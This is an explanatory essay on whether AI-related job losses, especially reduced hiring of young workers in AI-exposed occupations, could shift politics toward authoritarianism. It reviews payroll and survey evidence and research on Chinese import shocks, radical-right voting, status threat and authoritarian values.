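# Could AI job losses raise support for authoritarian control of AI?

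## What would have to be true for AI job losses to bring authoritarian control of AI?

Economists and political scientists have studied for more than a decade how politics changes in places where many people lose work at once, mainly factory regions that lost jobs to foreign competitors or industrial robots. In many of the studies, the affected regions moved toward radical parties, and some researchers also found more authoritarian attitudes there. Generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, has raised the question of whether the same could happen among office workers.

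The worry goes beyond elections. Advanced AI may itself become a source of power, useful for surveillance, persuasion and war, and a leader who rises on economic anger might end up holding it. Authoritarian control of AI, as the term is used here, means power over advanced AI in the hands of a ruler or small group that courts, legislatures and elections cannot effectively check. For job losses to lead there, four things would have to happen:

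1. AI causes a labor shock, which is a fall in demand for certain workers, fast enough that many cannot move to equally good jobs.
2. The shock moves people toward authoritarian politics.
3. Their support puts unchecked leaders in power, or frees sitting leaders from the limits on them.
4. Those leaders take control of advanced AI.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain is less likely than any single step. For illustration, if each of the four steps had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Even if this chain is unlikely, authoritarian control of AI could still result from a coup or a war without any job losses.

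AI job losses might also not lead to authoritarian control of AI if governments compensate the people who lose out, through income support, redistribution or similar payments. Even if there is a political backlash against AI or those blamed for the losses, it need not favor strongmen. Voters angry at AI companies might instead elect legislators who promise to rein the companies in.

### Radical votes, authoritarian values and strict regulation

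Voting for a radical party, holding authoritarian values, and wanting the state to regulate AI strictly are different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion on this subject.

Voters can choose only among the parties on offer, so a laid-off worker may vote for a radical-right party because of its position on tariffs, or to punish the government, without wanting a government that ignores judges. Radical-right parties combine nativism (the view that a country belongs first to its native-born group) with strict law and order, and often with impatience toward representative institutions. Some are also populist, meaning that they set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, but populism can exist without authoritarian values.

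Authoritarian values are a preference for order and conformity, imposed by force if necessary. Researchers measure them with survey questions, such as whether it is more important for a child to learn obedience or independence. Someone can hold these values all their life and always vote for a mainstream party.

Support for strict regulation of AI is an opinion about one technology. Supporters might want the government to test AI models before release, license the companies that build them, or ban some uses.

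Radical votes can lead to authoritarian rule by putting people in office who then remove the checks on their own power. Authoritarian values make the public more tolerant of such leaders. For example, a leader who defies a court loses less support among voters who put order first. Support for strict AI rules neither puts such leaders in office nor makes the public more tolerant of them, whatever voters want from regulation.

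Authoritarian control of AI means unchecked power over it, which strict regulation need not create. A legislature could set up an agency that can refuse to license any new AI model, with its powers limited by statute, its decisions open to appeal in court, its budget controlled by the legislature, and its head protected from dismissal by a president who dislikes a ruling. The agency could be very hard on AI companies, and still nobody would have unchecked power over AI. Drug regulators work roughly this way. They can keep a medicine off the market, but they answer to courts and legislatures. A country with hardly any AI rules could still be under authoritarian control if its ruler commanded the strongest systems through the army or a friendly company and had no court or parliament to fear.

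Strict AI rules could strengthen a leader more than loose ones would if no one protected the regulator's independence. A leader who can sack the agency's head and ignore the courts can use the power to license AI to decide who may have it. But the danger in that case comes from the loss of checks on the leader, which voters who ask for tough AI rules have not asked for.

### How researchers measure a shock

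To find out whether lost jobs change politics, it is not enough to compare people who lost work with people who kept it, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Most research on imports and robots uses a shift-share design instead. This method measures a region's shock by combining its earlier mix of industries (the shares) with national or worldwide changes in each industry (the shifts). For an import shock, which is a labor shock that foreign competition causes, the formula is:

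exposure of a region = the sum, over all industries, of (share of the region's workers in the industry) × (national rise in imports per worker in that industry)

If textile imports rise by $10,000 for every textile worker in the country, a region with 20% of its workers in textiles has an exposure of 0.20 × $10,000, or $2,000 per worker. A region with 2% has an exposure of $200. If furniture imports also rise by $5,000 per furniture worker, and 10% of the first region's workers make furniture, its exposure rises by another $500.

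The researcher then checks whether the more exposed regions changed more. If, leaving furniture aside, a radical party gains 3 points in the first region and 1.2 points in the second, the gains differ by 1.8 points and the exposure by $1,800, or one point per $1,000. Real studies fit a line through many regions and account for other differences between them.

Imports can rise for reasons other than stronger foreign competition. A country may import more textiles because foreign factories have become better and cheaper, which is the shock researchers want to study. It may also import more because its own shoppers are richer, in which case local mills could be doing well too, or because its own mills are failing for reasons unrelated to trade. Researchers therefore add an instrument, a second variable that moves with the shock but has no other connection to local conditions. For the "China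 shock", the import shock that followed China's export growth from the 1990s, they use the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries. If imports of Chinese textiles rise sharply in Germany, Spain and Australia at the same time as in the United States, the likely cause is in China. The analysis then uses only the part of the rise in American imports that the other countries' imports predict.

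Robot exposure is the extent to which industrial robots could replace a region's jobs or a worker's kind of job, given how many robots firms are installing. Firms may buy robots because business is booming, so studies of robot exposure also need an instrument. Researchers use robot adoption in the same industries abroad.

The instrument fails if something else affects all the rich countries at once, such as a shared change in what people buy. It also doesn't correct for other differences between regions with different industry shares. Textile towns, for example, differ from other towns in schooling and age and might have drifted toward radical parties anyway, so careful studies compare regions with similar amounts of manufacturing and check whether their voting already differed before the shock. Because the method only compares regions with each other, a shift-share study would show no effect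 if a shock moved every region's vote by the same amount.

Research on AI and jobs uses a similar comparison, usually with occupations in place of regions. AI exposure is the extent to which AI can do, or is already doing, an occupation's tasks. It does not measure whether the worker gains or loses. In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues describe one common score, which is the average of the scores for an occupation's tasks. A task counts 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes at the same quality, 0.5 if that would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count 1, two count 0.5 and four count 0, scores 0.5.

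A good instrumental variable is harder to find for AI, because the same chatbots reached most rich countries at about the same time. Most studies so far compare jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs before and after November 2022, so anything else that affected the exposed jobs in those years can look like an effect of AI.

### Has AI caused a labor shock?

The largest gap appears in American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked headcount by age.

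The researchers found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. These figures compare two groups of jobs, so they do not mean that 19% of young workers lost theirs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

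Almost all of this came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The losses were largest in occupations where usage records from the chatbot Claude show that people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI alongside their own work.

It is less certain how much of the gap is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. Without any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves that number unchanged. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces it to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates,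 education and remote work together reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may have happened to graduate jobs, or the adjustment may remove part of the effect of AI, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The two groups of occupations had also moved apart at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, though the exposed ones were back near their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation flawed when the estimated gap was 16%.

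Government records support the payroll findings, which helps because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used American administrative data on workers aged 22 to 24, grouped by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

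The evidence from Europe is more mixed. Using online résumés from large firms, Bagnoli and colleagues found that early-career employment shrank after 2022 in both the United States and the European Union, and shrank more in exposed groups. The declines were similar in size in both places after they adjusted for shocks to individual firms. For France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. So the change in France is mostly in who gets a permanent contract, with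 little change in the number of people at work.

Norway should be a good place to look for early job losses from AI, since 35% of its workers used generative AI on the job in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono tried three methods there and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable. They saw a slight tendency in that direction but did not attribute it to AI.

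Statistics Canada's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of an AI shock. Its economists used labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and divided jobs by whether AI was likely to replace the worker or help them. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported in November that the economists found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or pushed more people out of work. The table gives hiring rates from the monthly surveys for employees aged 15 to 29.

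| Type of job | Six months before November 2022 | Six months before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| More open to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Hiring fell more where AI matters less, the opposite of what would happen if AI were displacing workers. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Mehdi also said the effects of tariffs and rapid population growth are hard to separate from those of AI. The Bank of Canada, which starts its comparison in 2019, did find a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, again because unemployed people had more trouble finding work, not because more people lost their jobs.

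On this evidence, AI has probably reduced demand for some young workers in the United States, and perhaps in France. Whether that is a labor shock depends on where those workers went. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. Headcounts cannot show whether the added jobs were as good as the ones that disappeared. If they were much worse, the shock is real but so far small, because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample.

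A slowdown in hiring also differs from the shocks that most of the political research covers. When a mill closes, people with mortgages and long careers lose their jobs in the same town in the same month. A hiring slowdown mostly affects people at the start of their working lives, many of whom aren't tied to one place, and they may find it hard to tell whether AI played a part. Shift-share studies of regions could easily miss a political reaction spread so thinly.

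People may react before the losses arrive, however. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the net effect on jobs as still uncertain, because AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity enough to increase demand for them. It cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought that AI puts jobs at risk. Political scientists use the term status threat for the fear that one's group or occupation is losing its standing, whether or not income falls. If that fear changes votes, the political steps in the chain could begin without a measurable labor shock. The studies of imports and robots would then be a weaker guide, since they measured places where jobs had already been lost.

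## Did competition from imports push voters toward the extremes?

The China shock is the best-studied case of lost jobs changing votes. In most of the main studies, places that faced more competition from Chinese goods moved toward nationalist or strongly conservative candidates. The shifts were small, from about 0.1 to 2 percentage points of the vote, and researchers disagree about whether the voters who moved were the ones hurt by the competition.

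### The United States, 2000 to 2016

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, followed American politics over five presidential elections. They measured exposure to Chinese imports in each commuting zone, a cluster of counties where people both live and work, and matched it to votes, campaign donations and television ratings. Their effect sizes compare a high-exposure place, more exposed than three-quarters of the country, with a low-exposure place, more exposed than only a quarter.

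Between 2004 and 2012, the conservative channel Fox News's share of the cable news audience rose 5.2 percentage points more in places with high exposure to import competition than in low-exposure places, although people there did not watch more cable news overall. From 2002 to 2010, donations to congressional campaigns from liberal donors grew about 35% more in high-exposure districts, and those from conservative donors about 23% more, with no clear difference among centrist donors.

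Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of a Republican winning a seat in the House of Representatives rose 11.8 percentage points more in high-exposure districts, yet the Republican share of the vote did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. A party can win more seats with a smaller share of the vote if it loses votes in safe districts and gains them in close ones. For example, if a party slips from 70% to 66% in two safe districts and climbs from 48% to 51% in two close ones, its average share falls by half a point but it wins two more seats. Autor and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, though their separate estimates for safe and close districts are too imprecise to prove it.

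The new seats went mainly to the right wing of the party. Autor and colleagues count Republicans as conservative if their donors place them to the right of the party's 2002 midpoint. By 2016, high-exposure districts had become 13.2 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if imports had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance up to one time in ten.

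The political effect of import competition depended on a county's racial makeup. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were the majority, conservative Republicans gained. In counties where they were a minority, liberal Democrats became 21.5 points more likely to win by 2016, and moderate Democrats 21.1 points less likely. Liberal Democrats were therefore replacing moderates in their own party, while conservative Republicans were taking seats from Democrats. Because about 86% of districts were mostly white, the net gain went to Republicans. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely, but the liberal gains in minority areas are among their more precise results.

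Presidential votes moved much less. The Republican share rose about 0.9 points more in high-exposure counties between 2000 and 2008, and about 1 point more between 2000 and 2016. The estimate for 2000 to 2008 is 3.5 times as large when the researchers adjust only for local industries and occupations as when they also adjust for geography, population and past voting. Still, in a related note, the same economists calculated that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency. That calculation assumes that imports affected the election only through local vote shares.

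### Western Europe, Brexit and Germany

European voters usually have radical parties to choose from, so the effect is easier to see there. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) covers 76 national elections in fifteen Western European countries from 1988 to 2007. It compares districts only with others in the same country and election, which removes the effect of anything that influenced a whole country at once, such as an unpopular government.

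In the average region, imports from China rose by 80 euros per worker in the two years before an election. The 50-euro gap between a high-exposure and a low-exposure region raised the radical-right vote by about 0.7 percentage points. Radical-right parties averaged 5% of the vote in these elections, so the effect is modest but not trivial. The party chosen by the middle voter in each district also shifted to the right, so the change was not confined to fringe voters.

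Workers who lose from trade move right even though left-wing parties traditionally promise to support them. To explain this, Stanig and Colantone (2018), summarizing the published version of the study, point to radical-right parties' combination of free-market policies at home and protection from foreign competition. Voters who no longer expect anyone to compensate them may prefer a party that promises to stop the imports.

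Colantone and Stanig found a larger effect in the 2016 Brexit referendum. *Global Competition and Brexit* (2016) compared each British region's result with its exposure to the growth of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. In regions with one standard deviation more exposure (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), the Leave share was about 2 percentage points higher. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%. But voting to leave the European Union isn't the same as voting for a radical party. People in regions with weak economies may have wanted to punish David Cameron, the prime minister who campaigned for Remain.

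The effect was smallest in Germany. Dippel, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *Instrumental Variables and Causal Mechanisms*, studied trade with China and Eastern Europe in up to 408 counties from 1987 to 1998 and from 1998 to 2009. They measured the growth in each county's import competition minus the growth in its exports. An extra 1,350 euros of net imports per worker (one standard deviation) raised the extreme-right vote share by 0.12 percentage points, about 28% of those parties' average gain of 0.43 points per decade. Imports had no significant effect on turnout or on the vote for mainstream or far-left parties.

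Dippel and colleagues think the effect was small because Germany's extreme-right parties had neo-Nazi ties that most voters found repellent, and the country had no equivalent of Marine Le Pen or Nigel Farage. *The Economic Mechanism Behind the Populist Backlash to Globalization*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking summary of the later published version, describes what happened after a more acceptable party, the Alternative for Germany (AfD), was founded in 2013. Every point of the vote that import competition had given the far right by 2009 became two points for the AfD in the 2017 election.

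The German research also separates the effect of lost jobs from other effects of trade. The damage to the labor market alone would have raised the far-right vote by 0.21 points. Other effects, perhaps cheaper or more varied goods and more contact with foreigners, lowered it by about 0.09, leaving a net increase of 0.12. Trade without job losses would therefore have reduced support for the far right. Dippel and colleagues also found that imports moved votes only in the second period, after Germany had loosened its labor rules and when employment responded more strongly to trade. Both results suggest that job losses mattered more than dislike of foreign goods.

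The table puts the four main estimates side by side. The last column cannot rank the shocks, because the comparisons and the outcomes differ.

| Study | Place and period | Comparison | Extra vote in the more exposed place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | United States, 2000–2016 | High-exposure and low-exposure counties | Republican for president, about 1 point |
| Colantone and Stanig | Fifteen Western European countries, 1988–2007 | High-exposure and low-exposure regions | Radical right, 0.7 points |
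| Colantone and Stanig | United Kingdom, 2016 referendum | Regions one standard deviation apart | Leave, 2 points |
| Dippel and colleagues | Germany, 1987–2009 | Counties one standard deviation apart | Extreme right, 0.12 points |

### Shocks that helped the left or hurt whoever was in office

Not every study finds a move to the right. Che and colleagues (2016), whose results Autor and colleagues discuss, found that Democrats gained vote share in American counties that faced more Chinese competition. For Congress, this does not conflict with the Republican gains in seats, since Autor and colleagues also found that the Republican vote share fell slightly. The two studies disagree about presidential elections. Che and colleagues pooled the elections from 1992 to 2008, including those in which a sitting president was running, and reported a single estimate from a demanding set of controls.

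Margalit (2011) and Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2017) found that voters punish incumbents when imports eliminate jobs. If that were the only effect, exposed places would swing toward whichever party was out of power, and a shock would have no lasting political direction. This could explain some of the Republican gains in Congress, all of which came while Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president. It fits the 2008 presidential election badly. After eight years under George W. Bush, a Republican, angry voters should have turned against the Republican candidate, John McCain, but high-exposure counties moved toward him.

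Economic gains also have mixed effects. INET reports that nationalist parties in Germany lost support in counties that gained from new export markets, as one would expect if hardship drives the radical vote. But Brazilian regions that gained from exports shifted to the right, so a rightward shift alone does not show that a region has suffered economically.

The kind of work affected may matter too. According to IZA World of Labor's *Populism and the skill content of globalization*, right-wing populism rises with globalization in low-skill work and falls with globalization in high-skill work. Early signs of AI's effect on hiring have appeared in jobs that employ many graduates, so the import studies may apply less to those workers than to factory workers.

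### How much of the rise in populism do economic shocks explain?

Single studies can mislead, because a striking result is easier to publish than a finding of no effect. A meta-analysis, which combines the estimates of many studies, can check for this. Scheiring and co-authors conducted one using 144 estimates from 36 studies of how economic hardship affects support for populists. The figures here come from *Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a critical essay on their work. Populism is a broader category than the radical right, and hardship here includes austerity and people's sense of being worse off as well as imports.

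The headline result is that economic hardship explains about a third of the recent rise in populism. The average partial correlation between hardship and populist support is only 0.058, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that, once the other factors in a study are held fixed, hardship accounts for about 0.3% (0.058 squared) of the remaining differences in populist support.

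The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose populists rise from 10% of the vote to 16%, and hardship is responsible for 2 of the 6 added points. Hardship then explains a third of the rise, but it has changed the votes of only 2 in every 100 people, and knowing who suffered hardship would help little in predicting how any one person votes.

The figure of a third is probably too high. After a correction for publication bias, the average partial correlation falls from 0.058 to 0.016, a drop of more than 70%. According to the essay, the third should not be cut by the same proportion, because a partial correlation does not convert directly into a share of the rise. The drop is still a strong reason to expect the true effect to be smaller than the published estimates.

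Import competition has raised support for populists less consistently than some other kinds of hardship. It raised support in 28 of 47 estimates and had no effect or a negative one in the other 19. The results for labor market insecurity were similar, with 24 positive and 18 not. Austerity and people's own sense of hardship had more consistent effects. But it is hard to tell whether a sense of hardship causes populist support, since supporters of an opposition party often describe the economy as worse than it is.

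Colantone and Stanig's estimate implies that the average Chinese import shock added about 1 percentage point to the radical right's 5% vote share in Western Europe. Regional studies compare regions with each other, so this figure is valid only if voters in regions with no shock did not react to shocks elsewhere.

### Status threat or hardship?

The sharpest challenge to the economic account comes from *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), in which the political scientist Diana Mutz tested the "left behind" thesis. This is the idea that Americans who had lost jobs or whose wages had stagnated turned to Donald Trump in 2016 out of frustration. Her main evidence was a panel survey that interviewed the same 1,200 voters in 2012 and 2016, according to Penn Almanac's *Status, Not Economic Hardship, Drove Voters in 2016*. This let her see who had changed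 and what else had changed for them.

Mutz attributed the shift to Trump to traditionally high-status Americans, mainly whites, who felt that growing racial diversity at home and the country's loss of dominance abroad threatened their position. She concluded that personal finances did not explain the shift. If hardship had driven it, people whose finances had worsened should have moved toward Trump more than others.

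The sociologist Stephen Morgan analyzed the same data and disagreed. In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), he argued that status threat and material interests are too entangled in Mutz's one-time surveys for anyone to estimate how important each is. The dispute is largely about how to classify voters' views. Many people who moved to Trump opposed trade and immigration and saw China as a threat. Mutz counts these views as signs of status threat, while Morgan counts them as material interests, or as a mixture of material interests and foreign policy. For example, a machinist in Ohio might want tariffs on Chinese steel products. The economy explains much of the machinist's vote if that opinion is economic but little if it is about national pride, and the survey data are the same in both cases.

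In *Response to Morgan*, Mutz (2018) defended her labels with earlier research on where such opinions come from. People's views on trade reflect what they think it does to the country, and are much more closely related to their racial attitudes and sense of national superiority than to their own industry or skills. Studies of views on immigration find much the same. Seeing China as a threat is not correlated with income. Mutz mentions an exception, in which technology workers' views on visas for skilled Indian workers did reflect their own interests. Self-interest can therefore matter when a policy directly threatens a particular occupation.

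Mutz and Morgan also disagree about whether models should control for party loyalty. Morgan thinks the fairer models leave it out, because education shapes it. Mutz replies that people form party attachments early and rarely change them, so a model without party loyalty is explaining votes that people cast out of habit. Fewer than 10% of voters switch between the major parties from one presidential election to the next. Mutz has the better case on this point, because the aim is to explain why some people changed their vote.

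In a Hoover Institution essay, the political scientist Morris Fiorina treats the exchange as an example of a wider problem, in which one researcher's cultural variable is another's economic variable. It would help to know whether economic shocks cause the attitudes that Mutz measured, and the Brexit research has evidence on this. When Colantone and Stanig added attitudes toward immigration to their analysis of individual voters, those attitudes strongly predicted a Leave vote, and the import shock had little predictive power left. But attitudes were more hostile in regions with a larger import shock, and had no clear relationship to how many immigrants lived there. This suggests that imports affected the vote by making attitudes more hostile, an effect that a model containing both variables would hide.

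The published version is less stark about immigration. Colantone and Stanig (2018) found that Leave did better where more people had arrived from countries that had recently joined the European Union, but not where there were more immigrants overall.

In economic models that Autor and colleagues discuss, a shock to jobs makes people identify more with a group such as the white working class and less with an economic class. They then want more protection from foreign goods but less redistribution. If these models are right, status threat is one way a shock to jobs changes votes, and it does not compete with the economic explanation. The American evidence fits the models, since white and minority areas reacted to the same shock in opposite directions. But Autor and colleagues say they cannot distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, in which groups compete for shrinking public money.

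### Why a region can shift when personal hardship predicts little

Regional studies find that imports moved votes, while many surveys find that personal hardship does not. Both can be right, because a region with many laid-off workers may vote for Trump even if the laid-off workers themselves do not. Mutz criticizes Morgan's earlier work for drawing conclusions about individuals from regional data, an error known as the ecological fallacy. Her criticism applies to claims about who changed their vote, and does not show that the regional effect is false.

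The simplest explanation is that people respond to what is happening around them as well as to their own situation, which political scientists call sociotropic voting. Suppose a region has 100,000 voters and factory closures put 3,000 of them out of work. If the closures make every voter 2 points more likely to choose a radical party, the party gains 2,000 votes, only 60 of them from people who lost their jobs. A survey within the region would show no difference between laid-off workers and everyone else, but a comparison with a similar region that had no closures would show a gap of 2 points. If only the laid-off workers had reacted, each would have had to become 67 points more likely to choose the party for it to gain as many votes.

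Colantone and Stanig found this pattern twice. In Western Europe, the import shock affected the votes of service workers and public employees, whose jobs Chinese goods did not threaten, about as much as those of other people. In Britain, it affected the votes of every group except the retired. Researchers in Mutz's field have long known something similar about national politics: the party in power does better when the economy grows, but the votes of people who personally gained don't explain this.

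In Germany, by contrast, Dippel and colleagues used a household survey that follows the same people over many years and found that the move toward the extreme right came entirely from low-skilled manufacturing workers. The findings may differ because voters had different options. A party with neo-Nazi ties might attract only the people who lost most, while a broader party or a referendum could also draw in their neighbors. If so, who supports the radical option depends on how respectable it has become.

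A survey the size of Mutz's is also too small to reliably detect effects as small as those in the regional studies. If 1,200 people were split into two equal groups and a tenth of them switched parties between two elections, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 3.5 points. Autor and colleagues found an effect on the presidential vote of about 1 point, which a survey of that size could miss even though it could decide a close election.

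Migration can also shift a region's vote without anyone changing their mind. INET notes that young and skilled people tend to leave declining areas. If a town has 100 voters, 10 of whom support a radical party, and 10 of the others move away, the party's share rises from 10% to about 11%. Migration may explain part of a regional effect, but not all of it, because some individuals in the German household survey did change their preferences.

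### How long do the effects last?

In the United States, the political change came late and outlasted the shock. The surge in Chinese exports was largely over by the end of the 2000s. Fox News had made about four-fifths of its eventual audience gain in places exposed to import competition by 2008, but the Republican advantage in House races appeared only in 2010, when the Tea Party movement brought many strongly conservative candidates into Congress. That advantage was still about as large in 2016. In Britain, Colantone and Stanig measured imports up to 2007, nine years before the Brexit vote. In Germany, places where trade had helped the far right by 2009 gave extra votes in 2017 to Alternative for Germany, which did not exist in 2009.

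In other research, Yotam Margalit reviewed studies of economic shocks and found that their effects on attitudes often fade and their effects on votes are limited. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2014) found that voting in Congress temporarily becomes more polarized after financial crises.

These findings may describe different situations. Someone who loses a job and finds another within a year has little reason to stay angry. In American regions that competed with Chinese imports, the loss of factory work was large and persistent, which gave voters the same grievance at every election. Parties can also prolong a reaction. Once a district has elected a conservative Republican, or a new party has organized in a region, voters there can still support that politician or party after their initial anger fades.

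If most young people shut out of office jobs exposed to AI soon find comparable work, Margalit's result is the better guide to AI's political effects, and any change in their politics should fade. If AI eliminates many jobs at the main employers in particular cities and nothing replaces them, the American factory regions are the closer parallel, and the largest political effects could come years after the jobs have gone.

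## Did import shocks make people more authoritarian, or only change their votes?

We can't tell from votes alone whether people came to want authoritarian rule. If losing factory jobs also made people more willing to see force used against those who don't conform, the effect could outlast any one politician. Researchers have looked for such a change in the United States and Western Europe, and the results from the two places only partly agree.

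### A survey of Americans in 2017

Ballard-Rosa, Jensen and Scheve (2018), in *Economic Decline, Social Identity, and Authoritarian Values in the United States*, set out to explain why the American reaction against globalization was so authoritarian. In September 2017, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,800 adults for them. Respondents rated 18 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), six on each of three themes:

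- Aggression is a willingness to use force, as in "Strong force is necessary against threatening groups."
- Submission is trust in authority, as in "Our leaders know what is best for us."
- Conventionalism is attachment to traditions and social norms.

Half of the statements express anti-authoritarian views, such as that police should avoid using violence against suspects. The researchers reversed the scores on these so that people who agree with everything are not counted as authoritarian. A person's overall score is the average of their scores on the three themes.

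They then matched each person to the growth of Chinese imports in the local commuting zone from 1991 to 2007, using a shift-share design with imports into eight other rich countries as the instrument. They called a county diverse if more than 30% of its people were not white, and about a third of respondents lived in such counties. The main analysis covers the 1,225 white respondents, because the theory is about how a majority group reacts to decline.

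### Why lost work might make people want conformity

The theory is a formal model of a society with a majority and a minority. People in it care about their income and also about their sense of worth, which depends partly on their group's standing and partly on their wages, since a good job gives a person a recognized place in family and community. Majority members also feel worse when minority members do not follow the majority's norms. How much worse depends on each person's taste for order and sameness, which the model treats as fixed. Events then unfold in four steps:

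1. A shock lowers the majority's wages, and with them its members' sense of worth.
2. Everyone votes on how severely to punish people who break the norms. Punishment costs everyone money, including those who vote for it.
3. Each minority member decides whether to conform. Conforming means giving up part of one's own identity, so people do it only if the punishment would hurt more.
4. Majority members feel better the more people conform.

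The model also assumes that majority members hate falling below their former sense of worth so much that they will pay to get it back. After a wage loss, they want just enough punishment to produce the conformity that makes up for it:

extra punishment wanted = (wage loss × importance of wages to self-worth + loss of group standing) × minority's share of the population ÷ taste for conformity

The minority's share appears in the formula because Ballard-Rosa and colleagues assume that members of a larger minority give up more by conforming, since they have a larger community of their own. They assume this loss rises with the square of the minority's share of the population. Suppose the majority needs 5 more people in every 100 to conform. If the minority is 10% of the population, half of it must conform. If the minority is 40%, only an eighth of it must, but each member who conforms gives up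 16 times as much, so the punishment needed is four times as severe.

The prediction of a larger effect in diverse areas depends on the cost rising more than in proportion to the group's size. If the cost rose only in proportion, the majority would want the same extra punishment in more and less diverse areas. If the cost did not rise at all, the majority would want less in the more diverse areas. Even if a survey showed larger effects in diverse areas, the reason could simply be that people there have a visible group to blame.

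### What the survey found

White respondents in places with more import competition gave slightly more authoritarian answers overall, but the link was statistically significant only in the instrumental-variable estimates. The link was much stronger in diverse counties, where an import shock two standard deviations larger went with about two-thirds of a standard deviation more authoritarianism. That is enough to move someone from the median to about the 75th percentile.

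The researchers describe the effect as about half as large in less diverse counties, but the coefficients in their main table with the instrument, 0.060 in less diverse counties and 0.158 in more diverse ones, put it nearer 40%. Without the instrument, the effect in less diverse counties was close to zero and not significant. Import competition made no difference to authoritarian values among the 562 non-white respondents, which is consistent with the model, where minority members never gain from punishing nonconformity.

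These effect sizes come from the 2018 draft. The version published under the same title in *International Studies Quarterly* (Jensen, Ballard-Rosa and Scheve, 2021) reports the same pattern for both values and votes. *The economic origins of authoritarian values* (Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues) reports a similar finding for Britain.

The effect on votes was also large. In diverse areas, an import shock two standard deviations larger raised the likelihood of voting for Trump by about 25 percentage points. In the instrumented estimate, the effect in less diverse areas was about a third of that size. Autor and colleagues found that the Republican presidential vote rose only about 1 percentage point more in high-exposure counties than in low-exposure ones.

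Part of the gap comes from differences in what the studies compared. Autor and colleagues compared places with more similar exposure and counted voters of every race, including minority voters, who tended to move left. They also measured how much the vote had changed since 2000, while the 2017 survey recorded only how people had voted in 2016. Some of the 25 points may therefore predate Chinese imports, since white voters in some diverse, import-exposed areas may have favored Republicans long before then. The figure is too large to use as an estimate of how much imports changed the vote.

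The result for values is fairly robust. It held when the researchers adjusted for income, religious belief and region, when they measured imports over other periods, and when they defined "diverse" as anything from the most diverse quarter of places to the most diverse half. But when they counted only the most diverse tenth, the extra effect of diversity shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer significant. If diversity strengthens the reaction, the reaction should be strongest in those places. This test is weak, though, because few white respondents live there and the comparison group then includes many fairly diverse counties. The main result also rests on only about 600 respondents in diverse counties, many of whom were not white.

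### Did anyone's values change?

Ballard-Rosa and colleagues surveyed people only once, in 2017, a decade after the period for which they measured imports. They found that white people in hard-hit, diverse areas were more authoritarian, but not that they had become more so. These people may already have been more authoritarian, or the areas' populations may have changed.

To check the first possibility, the researchers used the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of national surveys. They built rough measures of the same three themes from questions on the death penalty, child-rearing and moral traditions, and averaged the answers by county for the years before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Adjusting for these averages barely changed their main result.

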